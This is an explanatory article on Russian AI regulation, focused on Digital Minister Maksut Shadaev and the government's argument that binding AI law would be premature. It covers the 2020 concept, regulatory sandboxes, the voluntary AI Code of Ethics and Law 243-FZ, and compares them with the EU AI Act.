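# Maksut Shadaev's arguments against premature restrictive AI regulation in Russia

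## Shadaev, his ministry and Russia's AI rules before 2026

Maksut Shadaev (also spelled Shadayev) has been Russia's minister of digital development, communications and mass media since January 2020. For most of that time, Russia had no general law on artificial intelligence. People in and around the government defended this by arguing that binding AI laws would be premature and hold back Russian developers, and that voluntary codes should come first. This argument is now associated with Shadaev. Russia nevertheless adopted an AI law in July 2026, Law No. 243-FZ, which his ministry had drafted.

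Shadaev is a sociologist by training. He worked in IT companies from 1999 to 2004, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Shadayev for Russian digital development minister* (2024), and then held posts at the communications ministry, on the Kremlin staff, in parliament and in the government of the Moscow Region. In 2018 he became a vice president of Rostelecom, the state telecom company, and from 2019 he also ran its subsidiary RT Labs. Parliament approved him for another term as minister in May 2024.

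His department, the digital ministry for short, makes policy for the IT industry. Interfax's *Russian Deputy Digital Minister Kuchushev resigns* (2026) lists state support for Russian IT companies, the training of skilled workers and digital projects inside firms among one deputy minister's duties. Interfax (2026) also reported that the ministry works on the Data Economy national project, which includes the federal programme for AI. Since August 2024 the ministry has had a power that matters directly to AI developers. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova explain in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025) that it can require organisations that process personal data to anonymise the data and upload them to a state system, which assembles datasets. All three work for Sberbank, the state-run bank that develops the GigaChat model, so they are an interested party.

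### Who makes AI policy

President Vladimir Putin sets the direction of Russia's AI policy. He approved the national AI strategy by decree in 2019, and in February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI. Its tasks include coordinating federal and regional authorities and securing electricity for computing centres, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, co-chair the commission. Shadaev is an ordinary member. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard to newly created* (2026) lists him alongside the ministers of defence, finance and economic development, the head of the FSB, and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref.

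A government subcommittee below the commission does the more operational work: criteria for Russian AI models, plans for data centres and forms of state support. Grigorenko also heads it. The law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* lists eight ministers among the subcommittee's members, including Shadaev. By then, Grigorenko had also taken charge of coordinating a new AI development centre under the government, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025).

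When Shadaev took office, AI was mainly the responsibility of the Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation. Its *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) said the ministry was responsible for the federal AI project and for coordinating the government's AI roadmap with Sberbank. Its minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, co-chaired the AI subcommittee with Gref at the time. The ministry has kept part of this role. In June 2025 it was still running the competition that gives each winning AI research centre about 300 million roubles for the year, according to Skoltech (2025), a Moscow technology university and one of the winners. The digital ministry gained authority over AI later, starting with power over data. In August 2025 it presented a draft concept for AI regulation to 2030, which it had written with industry, according to www1.ru (2025). The 2026 law then made it the sole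 regulator, bne IntelliNews reported in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

A multi-party working group in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, began work on AI rules in spring 2025, as the consultancy Kesarev noted in *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025). Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's information policy committee, presented the 2026 bill in the Duma.

Putin's 2019 strategy also gave companies a formal role. It provided for an association of AI businesses and research organisations that would help write the action plan and propose amendments every three years. According to the economy ministry, businesses had formed the AI Alliance by December 2019. Its members were Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru Group, the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state's direct investment fund. Several of the firms that a binding AI law would cover have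 therefore helped to shape policy almost from the start.

A remark by Shadaev is thus safest to read as his ministry's position. It becomes the government's line when Grigorenko or Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin adopts it, and settled policy when it appears in a decree or an order. The date of a remark also matters, because Shadaev did not yet lead on AI law in 2020. Grigorenko outranks Shadaev on AI, but his statements are not evidence of what Shadaev thinks.

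### The strategy and the 2020 concept

The central premise of the case against early regulation predates Shadaev's time in office. It appears in paragraph 48 of the AI strategy, which Putin approved in October 2019 in the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The paragraph calls for adapted legal rules and ethical standards, and adds that "excessive regulation in this sphere might significantly slow the pace of development". The strategy contains no test for when regulation becomes excessive, but its aims are clearer from the measures that follow, which include easier access to data, simplified testing, fewer barriers to exports, common standards and a set of ethical rules. The necessary legal conditions were to be in place by 2024, and by 2030 Russia was to have a "flexible legal regulatory system" that both guarantees public safety and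 stimulates AI development.

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024. Neznamov and colleagues count 28 areas for regulation in the new text, compared with 9 in the old one, but the additions they describe are largely permissive. For large generative models, the aim is to remove unjustified legal constraints and define the limits of developers' responsibility.

The more detailed statement of the approach is a concept for regulating AI and robotics that Mishustin signed in August 2020, the Government of the Russian Federation's *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020). It covered the period to 2024. Its first principle is "stimulation as the basis of regulation", and several specific positions follow from that:

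- The mere use of AI is no ground for a restriction.
- Lawmakers should, where possible, avoid a single definition of AI for all sectors.
- Consumer uses of AI need no additional restrictions in the period to 2024.
- Liability law needs gradual adjustment and no radical change.
- Compulsory certification should be exceptional, and should never come before the relevant standards exist.

The concept allows restrictions where the risk of harm is high, but it defines that harm in two ways. The list of principles includes harm to people, to human rights or to the interests of society and the state. A few pages later, the exception covers only a high risk to citizens' life and health, and a separate provision bars technologies that clearly threaten defence or state security. The second wording is much narrower. A lending algorithm that unfairly rejected applicants might justify a restriction under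 the first but probably not under the second.

Under the concept, the government still wanted new legal acts on AI by 2024, provided they made development easier. It also acknowledged that low public trust was creating a demand for restrictions, and proposed examining whether potentially harmful consumer systems should have an emergency "red button" and a "black box" recorder. When Mishustin announced the approval, he said that all AI and robotics technologies must be safe for people, according to ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020). Ministries were to send their proposals for carrying out the concept to the economy ministry, another sign that it led on AI that year.

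By late 2024 the authorities had carried out more than half of the concept's provisions, according to Neznamov and colleagues. The concept expired on 31 December 2024 with no successor in force.

The government favoured self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules, over restrictions. For finance, the concept points mainly to the standards of self-regulatory organisations. For example, an association of brokers might set a standard for trading robots and discipline members who break it. Soft law is broader and covers codes, principles and declarations that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty, whoever writes them. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is soft law but not self-regulation, because states adopted it. Russia's voluntary AI Code of Ethics, which the AI Alliance developed, is both. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma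 and Artemenko, 2025) treats the code as the basis of Russian soft law on AI.

A framework law, by contrast, is binding. It is a short statute that sets definitions and powers and leaves the detail to later government decrees. Law No. 243-FZ is an example. bne IntelliNews reported that Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, criticised it for "delegating excessive authority" to the government.

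### Experimental legal regimes

Russia had no general AI law before 2026, but other binding rules applied to developers. A 2023 law requires owners of websites and apps to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms. Anyone harmed by an AI system could sue under ordinary civil law. A company also needed a person's written consent before making a legally significant decision about them solely by automated processing of their data, as the lawyers Daneliya and Kurbanov explain in *Development of AI regulations in Russia*. Some older rules were written for human operators and blocked AI products altogether. Transport was the clearest example. The government noted in the 2020 concept that transport law generally prohibited or severely limited vehicles operating without a human.

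Russia's answer to that problem is the experimental legal regime, or regulatory sandbox, created by Law No. 258-FZ of July 2020. A company or entrepreneur drafts a project and submits it to the authorities. If they approve it, the government issues a resolution setting up the regime and a programme for the trial. Selected legal requirements then stop applying, but only to the participants. The government hoped to write whatever worked into permanent law.

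In March 2022, for example, the government set up a regime for a Yandex company that tests self-driving cars. Neznamov and colleagues describe graded permissions. At set locations in Moscow, in the technology town of Innopolis and in the Sirius federal territory, a test driver has to sit in the driver's seat or the front passenger seat. In Innopolis and the Skolkovo innovation centre, the car may also travel with nobody in it while a human operator sets the route and keeps control remotely. A second regime followed in October 2022 for freight on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg and two other motorways. It runs for three years, and its participants include the truck maker KAMAZ and the retail groups Magnit and X5.

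At first there were few rules on harm. A July 2024 amendment required participants to insure their liability for damage to life, health or property, and provided for a commission to investigate each case of harm and give an opinion on who was responsible. The economy ministry wrote the commission's procedure. A permanent law on highly automated vehicles was still a draft in mid-2025, more than three years after the first of these regimes began.

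The exemptions can also remove protections. Buryaga and colleagues note that AI-assisted health care under an experimental regime is exempt from the usual requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council. Whether faster testing justifies this depends on how well the remaining safeguards work, and the harm commissions are too recent to provide much evidence.

These regimes are probably the best practical support for the case that Russia should wait before legislating, because they let the state learn from a trial before it sets a rule for everyone. But 13 of the 16 regimes that Buryaga and colleagues counted in 2025 concerned unmanned vehicles. A government can learn very little from trials of trucks and drones about chatbots or image generators, the products that much of the newer debate is about.

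### Russia's position in AI

The argument about protecting domestic developers depends on how strong they are. Boyarsky told the Duma that China, the United States and Russia are the three countries in the AI race. That is hard to reconcile with the figures bne IntelliNews set against his claim in July 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were on course for capital spending of $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026, while all Russian players together had $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware. The comparison is rough because the American total covers more than AI hardware, but even a tenth of it would be at least 25 times the Russian sum. One xAI campus near Memphis already operates at 1.3 gigawatts, while all of Russia's data centres combined have between 1.2 and 1.7 gigawatts.

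The relationship with China is closer to dependence. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that four of them, including Yandex's, build on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex says so in its own documentation. The exception was Sberbank's GigaChat, whose developers acknowledged taking inspiration from another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3. Kesarev was blunter than Boyarsky about Russia's position, describing the state's AI programme as one of "catch-up development".

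A weak industry can be a reason to spare it compliance costs, which small developers feel more than large ones, but neither of these two sources blames regulation for the gap. bne IntelliNews blames low investment, a shortage of chips under sanctions and too little computing capacity, with power companies around Moscow refusing to connect new data centres. Kesarev adds the fall in venture investment and the emigration of skilled staff since February 2022. Developers seem to have been fairly unconcerned about the rules. In surveys that Neznamov and colleagues cite, the share who saw AI regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The rules were light at the time, so the surveys cannot show how the respondents would have coped with strict ones.

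## The argument that binding AI law would come too early

Shadaev has spoken publicly about a code for the whole digital sector, replacing officials with AI, and getting small businesses to use AI. It is much harder to find a statement from him that an AI law would be premature. He may well have made one, since news agencies report only some of what a minister says, but the clearest version of the argument comes from Grigorenko.

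### Shadaev's own remarks

His remarks closest to the subject concern the Digital Code, a planned single statute for communications and information technology. In late November 2023 he said it would be ready in 2026 at the earliest. At the TAdviser SummIT conference on 28 May 2024, he said he expected a first version in mid-2025 and a draft in the Duma by the end of that year. Interfax's *Russian ministry expects to unveil draft Digital Code in mid-2025* (2024) also reports his reason for the code, which was that Russia already had a lot of digital regulation, "but it is very fragmented", and officials were constantly patching sectoral laws.

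That account does not mention AI. But Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reports that Alexander Khinshtein, then chair of the Duma's information policy committee, said in April 2024 that AI would be one of the Code's topics. If so, Shadaev was also indirectly giving a timetable for binding AI rules, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any AI law would be premature.

In April 2025 Shadaev told the Data Fusion forum in Moscow that half of all officials "can definitely be replaced" by AI, but that doctors and teachers could not. www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* reports no comments from him on regulation, but the remark shows that the minister whose department would soon draft the AI law also wanted the state to use AI heavily.

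On 12 November 2026, after the law had taken effect, Shadaev said at the CNews FORUM that the ministry would not exclude software written with generative AI from the official register of Russian software, which gives domestic products an advantage in state purchasing. CNews (2026) reported that this applies even to products written with language models developed abroad, although the ministry is considering ways to encourage companies to use Russian ones. Shadaev advised companies to watch their spending on AI services and the safety of the resulting code. Later that month he said that in spring 2027 developers would register at least two sovereign models, a category that the 2026 law singles out for support. According to the magazine Profile (2026), he wants such models to have priority in education, health care and public administration.

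### Grigorenko's two years

In February 2025 the government ruled out AI legislation for the next two years. "We do not believe that now is the time to start with regulation," Grigorenko said of rules on developing and applying AI. According to www1.ru's *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* (2025), the government's position is that premature restrictions could slow development and that Russia should first look at what happened in other countries. The government added that initiatives could also come too late.

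This left room for some binding rules. In December 2024 the government had sent the Duma a bill that would require developers to buy liability insurance for harm caused by their technologies. The government seems to have objected to rules on how companies build and use AI, but to have been willing to legislate on who pays when something goes wrong.

The two years would have run until February 2027, but in February 2026 Grigorenko's office said the government had begun drafting a framework law, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). The law would mainly restrict AI where mistakes could do serious harm, as in health care, education, the courts and public safety. Commercial companies would face no new requirements for now. The ministry's bill followed in March, and Putin signed the law in July, 17 months after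 Grigorenko's original statement.

Grigorenko still defends waiting as a general principle. On 24 September 2026 he told the state news service Vesti (2026) that regulating a technology at the start only slows it down, because engineers don't invent things to fit an existing set of rules. He rejected both extremes and said the state's skill lies in stepping in at the right moment with the right rules.

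### Timing and content

These statements mix two independent claims. The timing claim is that it is too early for any binding AI law. The content claim is that an AI law, whenever it comes, should not restrict developers.

Khinshtein disagreed that a law would come too early, but accepted much of the argument against restrictive rules. In 2024 he wanted a separate AI law that did not "arrest technical progress". Alexander Yushchenko, first deputy chair of the same Duma committee, took a similar position in June 2026. He told the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) that there should be a reasonable, non-prohibitive law that serves only to create conditions for AI's development. Elvira Nabiullina, who heads the central bank, agreed in May 2026 that the law needed basic concepts, but called overregulation the main AI risk, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main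 risk for AI development* (2026).

The argument based on timing alone comes from outside the government. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, argues in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом* that it is still too early to put even the principles of AI regulation into legislation. Grigorenko's statement of February 2025 also argued from timing, but only for a limited period. A year later, his office's description of the framework law concerned what the law would contain.

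Shadaev's promise about the software register only loosely fits the content claim, because it concerns programmers who use AI tools, while the dispute is mostly about duties for the companies that build and run AI systems. His timetable for the Digital Code, if anything, counts against the timing claim.

The two claims also need different evidence. The timing claim requires evidence that a law passed later would be better than one passed now and amended later, while the content claim requires evidence that restrictions would harm developers more than they would benefit everyone else. Russia's adoption of an AI law in July 2026 ended the timing claim as government policy, but not the content claim.

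### The four premises

The officials' statements add up to an argument for waiting with four premises:

1. AI changes faster than parliament can write and amend statutes. Grigorenko said this in September 2026.
2. People do not yet understand AI's harms well enough to know what to regulate. Grigorenko said this in the same interview, and Nabiullina made a similar point in May 2026.
3. The cost of complying weighs most on developers who are already behind, as Russia's are. This is a reconstruction. Officials say that early rules slow development, but they do not spell out who would pay most.
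4. Existing law and soft law are enough in the meantime. This too is a reconstruction of the government's view, although some Russian lawyers report it openly as the view of experts.

None of the four comes from Shadaev, though several of his remarks bear on them.

### Does AI change too fast for statutes?

Grigorenko said the field is growing so quickly that a new rule may be out of date by the day after tomorrow. That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, since a law that prescribed a particular safety test, for instance, might need amending within a year. It is a much weaker reason to avoid general duties. Russia's rules on compensation for damage and on written consent to automated decisions already apply to AI, and neither depends on how a model works.

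A framework law also eases the problem, because a government can change decrees more quickly than parliament can amend a statute. In October the ministry was preparing six decrees to flesh out the 2026 law, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). A supporter of waiting can reply that developers then have to plan around rules that officials may rewrite at short notice. Buryaga and colleagues take a middle position, favouring gradual lawmaking to avoid creating rigid barriers too early.

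The larger difficulty is that speed gives no reason to stop waiting, because the same argument will apply next year if AI develops as quickly as it did this year. Grigorenko answered that the state must wait for the right moment, but he did not explain how to recognise it. In February 2025 the government instead named a waiting period, which it later abandoned early. The case for waiting would be stronger if the government had promised to legislate after a specific event, such as the end of a certain set of trials or once courts had decided a certain number of AI cases.

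### Are the harms too poorly understood?

Grigorenko also told Vesti that it was unclear what to regulate. In May, Nabiullina had objected to detailed restrictions based on risks that she said "not everyone understands".

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in it and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Grigorenko's case for waiting relies on the early uncertainty about effects and leaves out the difficulty of acting later.

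How much that matters in Russia depends on how far AI has already spread. Grigorenko himself says that more than half of Russians use domestic AI models, and Shadaev's ministry estimates that 90% of Russian software companies actively use generative AI. A technology with so many users is no longer easy to change. Shadaev gave some support to the opposite view when he told the CNews FORUM that companies were still learning the technology and building prototypes, and had not yet produced large new products that could replace major corporate software. But he was explaining why few AI-built products had reached the software register.

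A small example from August 2026 suggests that late regulation can go ahead despite resistance. The ministry had drafted a government decree that would give it powers over AI safety. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) reported that business lobbyists tried to exempt online marketplaces because of the costs, and that the ministry refused. The marketplaces were by then among the largest operators of AI in Russia and had established services to defend.

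The ministry's papers on that decree also cite risks to citizens' life and health as a reason for state control of AI. The ministry, which drafted Russia's AI law, evidently thought it knew enough about some harms to act on them. Senator Artem Sheikin pointed to court cases as another source of knowledge. He told a Federation Council meeting on 19 June 2026 that Russian courts were already hearing cases involving AI, and he asked experts to concentrate on those disputes and on regulatory risks more than on theory (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026).

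Other warnings are vaguer. Vedomosti (2026) reported that Mikhail Shvydkoy, Putin's special representative for international cultural cooperation, said on the day of Grigorenko's interview that there could be no relaxing on AI regulation, and that he called the degradation of consciousness the main threat. A statute against that is hard to imagine, and Grigorenko could fairly cite his warning as an example of not knowing what to regulate.

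Supporters of waiting can also say that court cases reveal only the harms people have already suffered, while the worst ones may still be unknown. That is true, but waiting would reveal those harms only after people had suffered them. Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. A short law with a fixed review date would fit that advice better than a detailed code, and arguably better than no law. Supporters of waiting can reply that laws also become hard to change once agencies and companies have organised themselves around them.

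### Who bears the cost of complying?

A developer might fear even a modest law because a fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on smaller firms. Suppose that complying costs every firm 50 million roubles a year. That is 25% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in 200 million roubles, but 0.25% for one that takes in 20 billion.

Delays could do similar damage to a firm trying to catch up. According to CNews, Shadaev estimates that Russian language models are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. If a compulsory approval took three months (also an invented figure) and foreign rivals faced no such wait, a six-month lag would grow to nine months.

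But the first calculation depends on the cost being fixed. If complying cost each firm 0.5% of its revenue instead, the smaller one would pay 1 million roubles and the larger one 100 million. Lawmakers can bring costs closer to being proportional to revenue by exempting small firms or limiting the duties to high-risk uses. The example therefore supports careful drafting as much as delay.

It also has little bearing on the developers who matter most to the government. Sberbank and Yandex are behind their American and Chinese rivals, but they are very large by Russian standards, so a fixed cost would hurt them less than their smaller Russian competitors. If the rules applied to everyone who offers AI in Russia, foreign companies would bear the cost there too.

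Few real figures exist. CNews reported that the ministry estimated its August 2026 draft would cost AI developers, service owners and operators, including marketplaces, almost 3 billion roubles. At about 82 roubles to the dollar, that is about $36 million, or roughly 2% of what Russian companies had for AI hardware in 2026 by bne IntelliNews's count. The estimate is preliminary and comes from the ministry that wanted the powers, so it may be too low. The total also doesn't show how much small firms would pay. In November an expert interviewed by the radio station Business FM (2026) warned that a ministry document on AI could slow Russian models down by creating bureaucratic obstacles for companies.

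Shadaev's priorities suggest that other obstacles are larger than regulation. On 26 November 2026, again at TAdviser SummIT, he named three tasks, the news agency Prime (2026) reported. Businesses, including small and medium-sized ones, should adopt AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The country needed more computing infrastructure because its data centres were already heavily used. National infrastructure also had to contain attacks and recover from them better. He did not list lighter regulation, but only a fairly light law was in force at the time, so the omission does not show what effect a strict one would have had. It fits the earlier evidence that money, chips and electricity hold Russian developers back more than rules do.

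### Is existing law enough for now?

Daneliya and Kurbanov report that experts see no immediate need for comprehensive AI regulation in Russia and consider better ethical and technical standards sufficient. The concept that the digital ministry drafted with the AI Alliance in August 2025 is consistent with that view. According to www1.ru, it listed principles such as technological sovereignty, respect for people's autonomy and a ban on causing harm, but proposed no specific bills.

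Khinshtein had argued the opposite in April 2024. He welcomed the declarations on ethical AI that companies had accepted, but thought that a law had to follow. He said that only two Russian laws mentioned AI, and only in passing. He also asked why AI should be different from the internet, which the state already regulated.

The disagreement is partly about which laws to count. Khinshtein was counting laws that mention AI, while Neznamov and colleagues also consider laws that affect it without being about it, such as those on personal data. Shadaev's complaint about fragmentation, made a few weeks after Khinshtein's remarks, suggests that both were partly right, because a developer may be subject to many laws and still struggle to work out which ones apply.

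Sheikin's main point in June 2026 was that enforcement in AI matters was well ahead of regulation. Sheikin concluded that the rules then in preparation should reflect what happens in practice as well as the needs of progress. The same point could also support waiting, since people with a grievance can already go to court and lawmakers can learn from each case.

Courts are also limited in what they can do without new rules. A judge can award compensation to a patient whom a faulty diagnostic system has harmed, but that ruling does not make every hospital test its systems beforehand. A person who never learns that an algorithm rejected their application will not sue. Soft law could fill some of these gaps if companies followed it. But the government's 2020 concept had already lapsed when Grigorenko asked for more time in February 2025, so its interim arrangements were incomplete.

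## Voluntary codes and the contrast with the EU AI Act

The AI Code of Ethics, which companies first signed in October 2021, was the main candidate for guiding developers if Russia delayed legislation. Russian officials and lawyers often contrast their country's approach with the EU AI Act, a binding regulation that imposes stricter duties on riskier systems.

### What signatories agree to

The AI Alliance developed the code. Its backers discussed it at the Civic Chamber and the Federation Council before leading technology companies signed it at a forum on AI ethics, according to the *AI Ethics Code* website.

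The Russian text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, has six groups of principles. In the English version, *AI Ethics Code* (2023), the first group makes the "protection of the interests and rights of human beings" the key priority. The more specific rules include these:

- A person or a company, never the AI system, answers for the consequences of what the system does.
- Nobody may develop or use systems that can deliberately harm life, health, property or the environment.
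- Precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and developers should assess that risk at each stage of a system's life.
- Developers should tell each other about critical vulnerabilities.
- The use of "strong", or general-purpose, AI should be under state control.

The last rule is surprising for an industry code because it calls for state involvement that the rest of the document makes less necessary.

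The code covers only civilian AI, and only ethical matters that Russian law and technical regulations do not already settle, so its scope narrows whenever parliament passes a law on one of those matters. Joining is voluntary. Some rules use "must" and others "recommended", but the difference has little legal weight because signatories agree only to follow the code's "recommendations".

An organisation joins by applying to a commission, which keeps a public register. The AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat. After joining, the organisation should appoint an ethics officer, preferably within two months. As an incentive, compliance may count in an organisation's favour in decisions about whether to support it. The text contains no penalties and no procedure for expelling a signatory.

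### The digital ministry's part

Little evidence suggests that Shadaev or his ministry shaped the code. The economy ministry led AI policy in 2021. None of the 23 commission members listed on the code's website works for the digital ministry, and the member closest to the government comes from the government's Analytical Center.

Other officials have promoted the code. Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, attended one of the signing ceremonies. On 14 September 2026, two weeks after the new AI law took effect, he quoted the code in a lecture at a youth festival. RT (2026) reported him as saying that people must remain responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations. The foreign ministry has also hosted a meeting on AI ethics.

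A comparable endorsement from Shadaev is hard to find, though he may well have given one. The closest is a remark about programming at the CNews FORUM, where an interviewer asked whether government agencies were using AI to write code, whether "shadow" AI was a worry and how the ministry was limiting foreign models. According to CNews, Shadaev began by saying that the ministry's outlook was very positive and that it had set up a council to work out common practices and methods. Such practices are an early form of soft law, so the remark suggests that he is comfortable with that approach, at least for programmers, but it does not show that he thinks codes can replace legislation.

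### The code in practice

By April 2026 the code had 1,294 signatories. The total had passed 400 by mid-2024, and another 423 organisations, about a third of the April 2026 total, joined at a single technology congress later that year. Foreign organisations have also signed, including 33 from 22 countries on one occasion. These numbers show that the code is well known, but they are poor evidence of compliance because an organisation can join without changing any of its products.

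The commission has nevertheless produced a fair amount of guidance. Its first recommendation dealt with whom a self-driving car should endanger when it cannot avoid a crash, a version of the trolley problem. Others cover digital services, the transparency of algorithms and digital imitations of people. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (Neznamov, 2024) brings together discussions of 42 ethical issues, from data privacy to responsibility for the use of AI. The AI Alliance has presented a separate code for medicine.

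The commission is cautious about imposing duties in some of this guidance. When asked whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI, it said that telling them is desirable but should not be required in every case, because doing so may be unjustified or the use of AI may be obvious.

Anyone can use the website to report unethical uses of AI, and the commission promises a reply. One of its working groups is supposed to write criteria for compliance and assess signatories against them. The website's long list of events mentions no reprimands, expulsions or published assessments of named companies. Such an assessment would be the best available test of the code. The list is mostly publicity, so the commission may have dealt with some complaints privately, but a private reprimand would do little to deter other companies.

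### Why companies and critics disagree about codes

The practical case for a code is that it can be written quickly. The commission did not need a parliamentary vote to issue advice on digital imitations, and it can replace that advice when the technology changes. It can also draw on people who know the systems, since its members include the head of AI development at Yandex, as well as doctors, lawyers and philosophers. Foreign companies can sign a code too, even where a Russian court would struggle to enforce a statute against them.

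But the same expertise creates a conflict of interest. Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the commission and edited the white paper, is also a managing director at Sberbank. Even if he is fair-minded, he would be in a difficult position if someone complained about a Sberbank product, and the code has no outside body the complainant could appeal to.

The lack of penalties matters most when following the code is expensive. Suppose two companies sell software for assessing loan applications, and only one pays to test it properly for bias. The other saves the money and stays on the register. The company that tests might gain a better reputation, but only if customers can tell the two products apart. A law requiring both companies to test would remove the cost advantage of skipping it.

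Regulators can also write voluntary codes. In July 2025 the Bank of Russia presented one for AI in finance. It gives general guidance and imposes no strict requirements, according to Кузнецов (2025), a columnist for the magazine Bankovskoye Obozreniye. Because the Bank of Russia also supervises the banks, they probably have more reason to follow its code than a software company has to follow the AI Alliance's. The code fits the "soft" approach that Nabiullina favours, as Interfax reported.

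Law professor Yulia Kharitonova thinks it is too early to put even principles into legislation, but in *Правовые подходы к регулированию искусственного интеллекта* (2025) she describes a global shift from ethics codes and strategies to comprehensive regulation, citing the EU's law and China's plans for one. She also complains that Russian scholars pay much more attention to the EU than to China, which has regulated AI segment by segment. Her correction is useful because a country can have binding AI rules without copying the EU.

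### The 2025 concept

In August 2025 the digital ministry addressed the subject itself in the draft concept it wrote with the AI Alliance. The draft proposed no specific legislation. Two of the principles that www1.ru reported, respect for people's autonomy and a ban on causing harm, were already in the AI Code of Ethics. A third, technological sovereignty, has a weaker counterpart in the code's call for Russian software frameworks and model repositories. The draft would have changed very little for a company that had signed the code.

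The concept mattered mainly as a sign of the ministry's thinking, since officials use such documents as a guide when they write laws. In August 2025 the ministry was evidently content to begin with principles that industry had helped to choose, and it published a bill seven months later. The concept is the best evidence that Shadaev's department favoured soft law first, though it is evidence about the department rather than about Shadaev himself.

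### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sorts AI by what people use it for. Most systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. Neither the Act nor the Russian code covers military AI.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

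The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the developer must also show that it meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the developer assesses this itself, without an outside inspector.

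The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

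The maximum fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the duties for high-risk systems or general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure is normally the limit, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies to the fines that national authorities impose. A company with a turnover of €20 million that broke the high-risk rules would therefore face a fine of at most €600,000. This partly answers the worry that a binding law must crush small developers, though it does not reduce the cost of complying.

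The Act also allows voluntary codes. Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, and the Act encourages other companies to adopt codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. Unlike Russia's 2021 arrangement, the Act backs some of these commitments with a regulator and fines.

### The Act's timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for the uses listed in Annex III, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

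In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The proposal tied the start date to the availability of those standards, but set final deadlines of December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has since agreed on the package, and the high-risk duties are now to start in December 2027, according to the Ukrainian business outlet Ekonomichna Pravda.

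Supporters of the Russian approach can fairly point to this delay. Russia's 2020 concept had warned against compulsory certification before standards exist, and the EU ran into a similar problem. But the EU postponed only one part of the law. InternetUA (2026) reported in October that the EU had begun applying the Act more widely in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had already sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She expected countries now unwilling to regulate AI to return to the question fairly soon because of the risk of very serious incidents.

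### Software that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer uses software to read job applications and rank the candidates. In the EU, this is a high-risk use under Annex III. Suppose also that, in Russia, the retailer and the software's developer have both signed the code.

| | EU AI Act | Russian AI Code of Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The developer must look for likely bias in the data and act to prevent or reduce it | Signatories must check for intentional discrimination; tools to detect discrimination are recommended |
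| Risk assessment | Compulsory throughout the system's life | Recommended |
| Human oversight | The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system | People should be able to cancel significant decisions where this is reasonable |
| Telling applicants | Compulsory; applicants can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them | Recommended where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake |
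| Checks before use | The developer's own compulsory assessment | Voluntary certification |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |
| In effect | From December 2027 | On joining |

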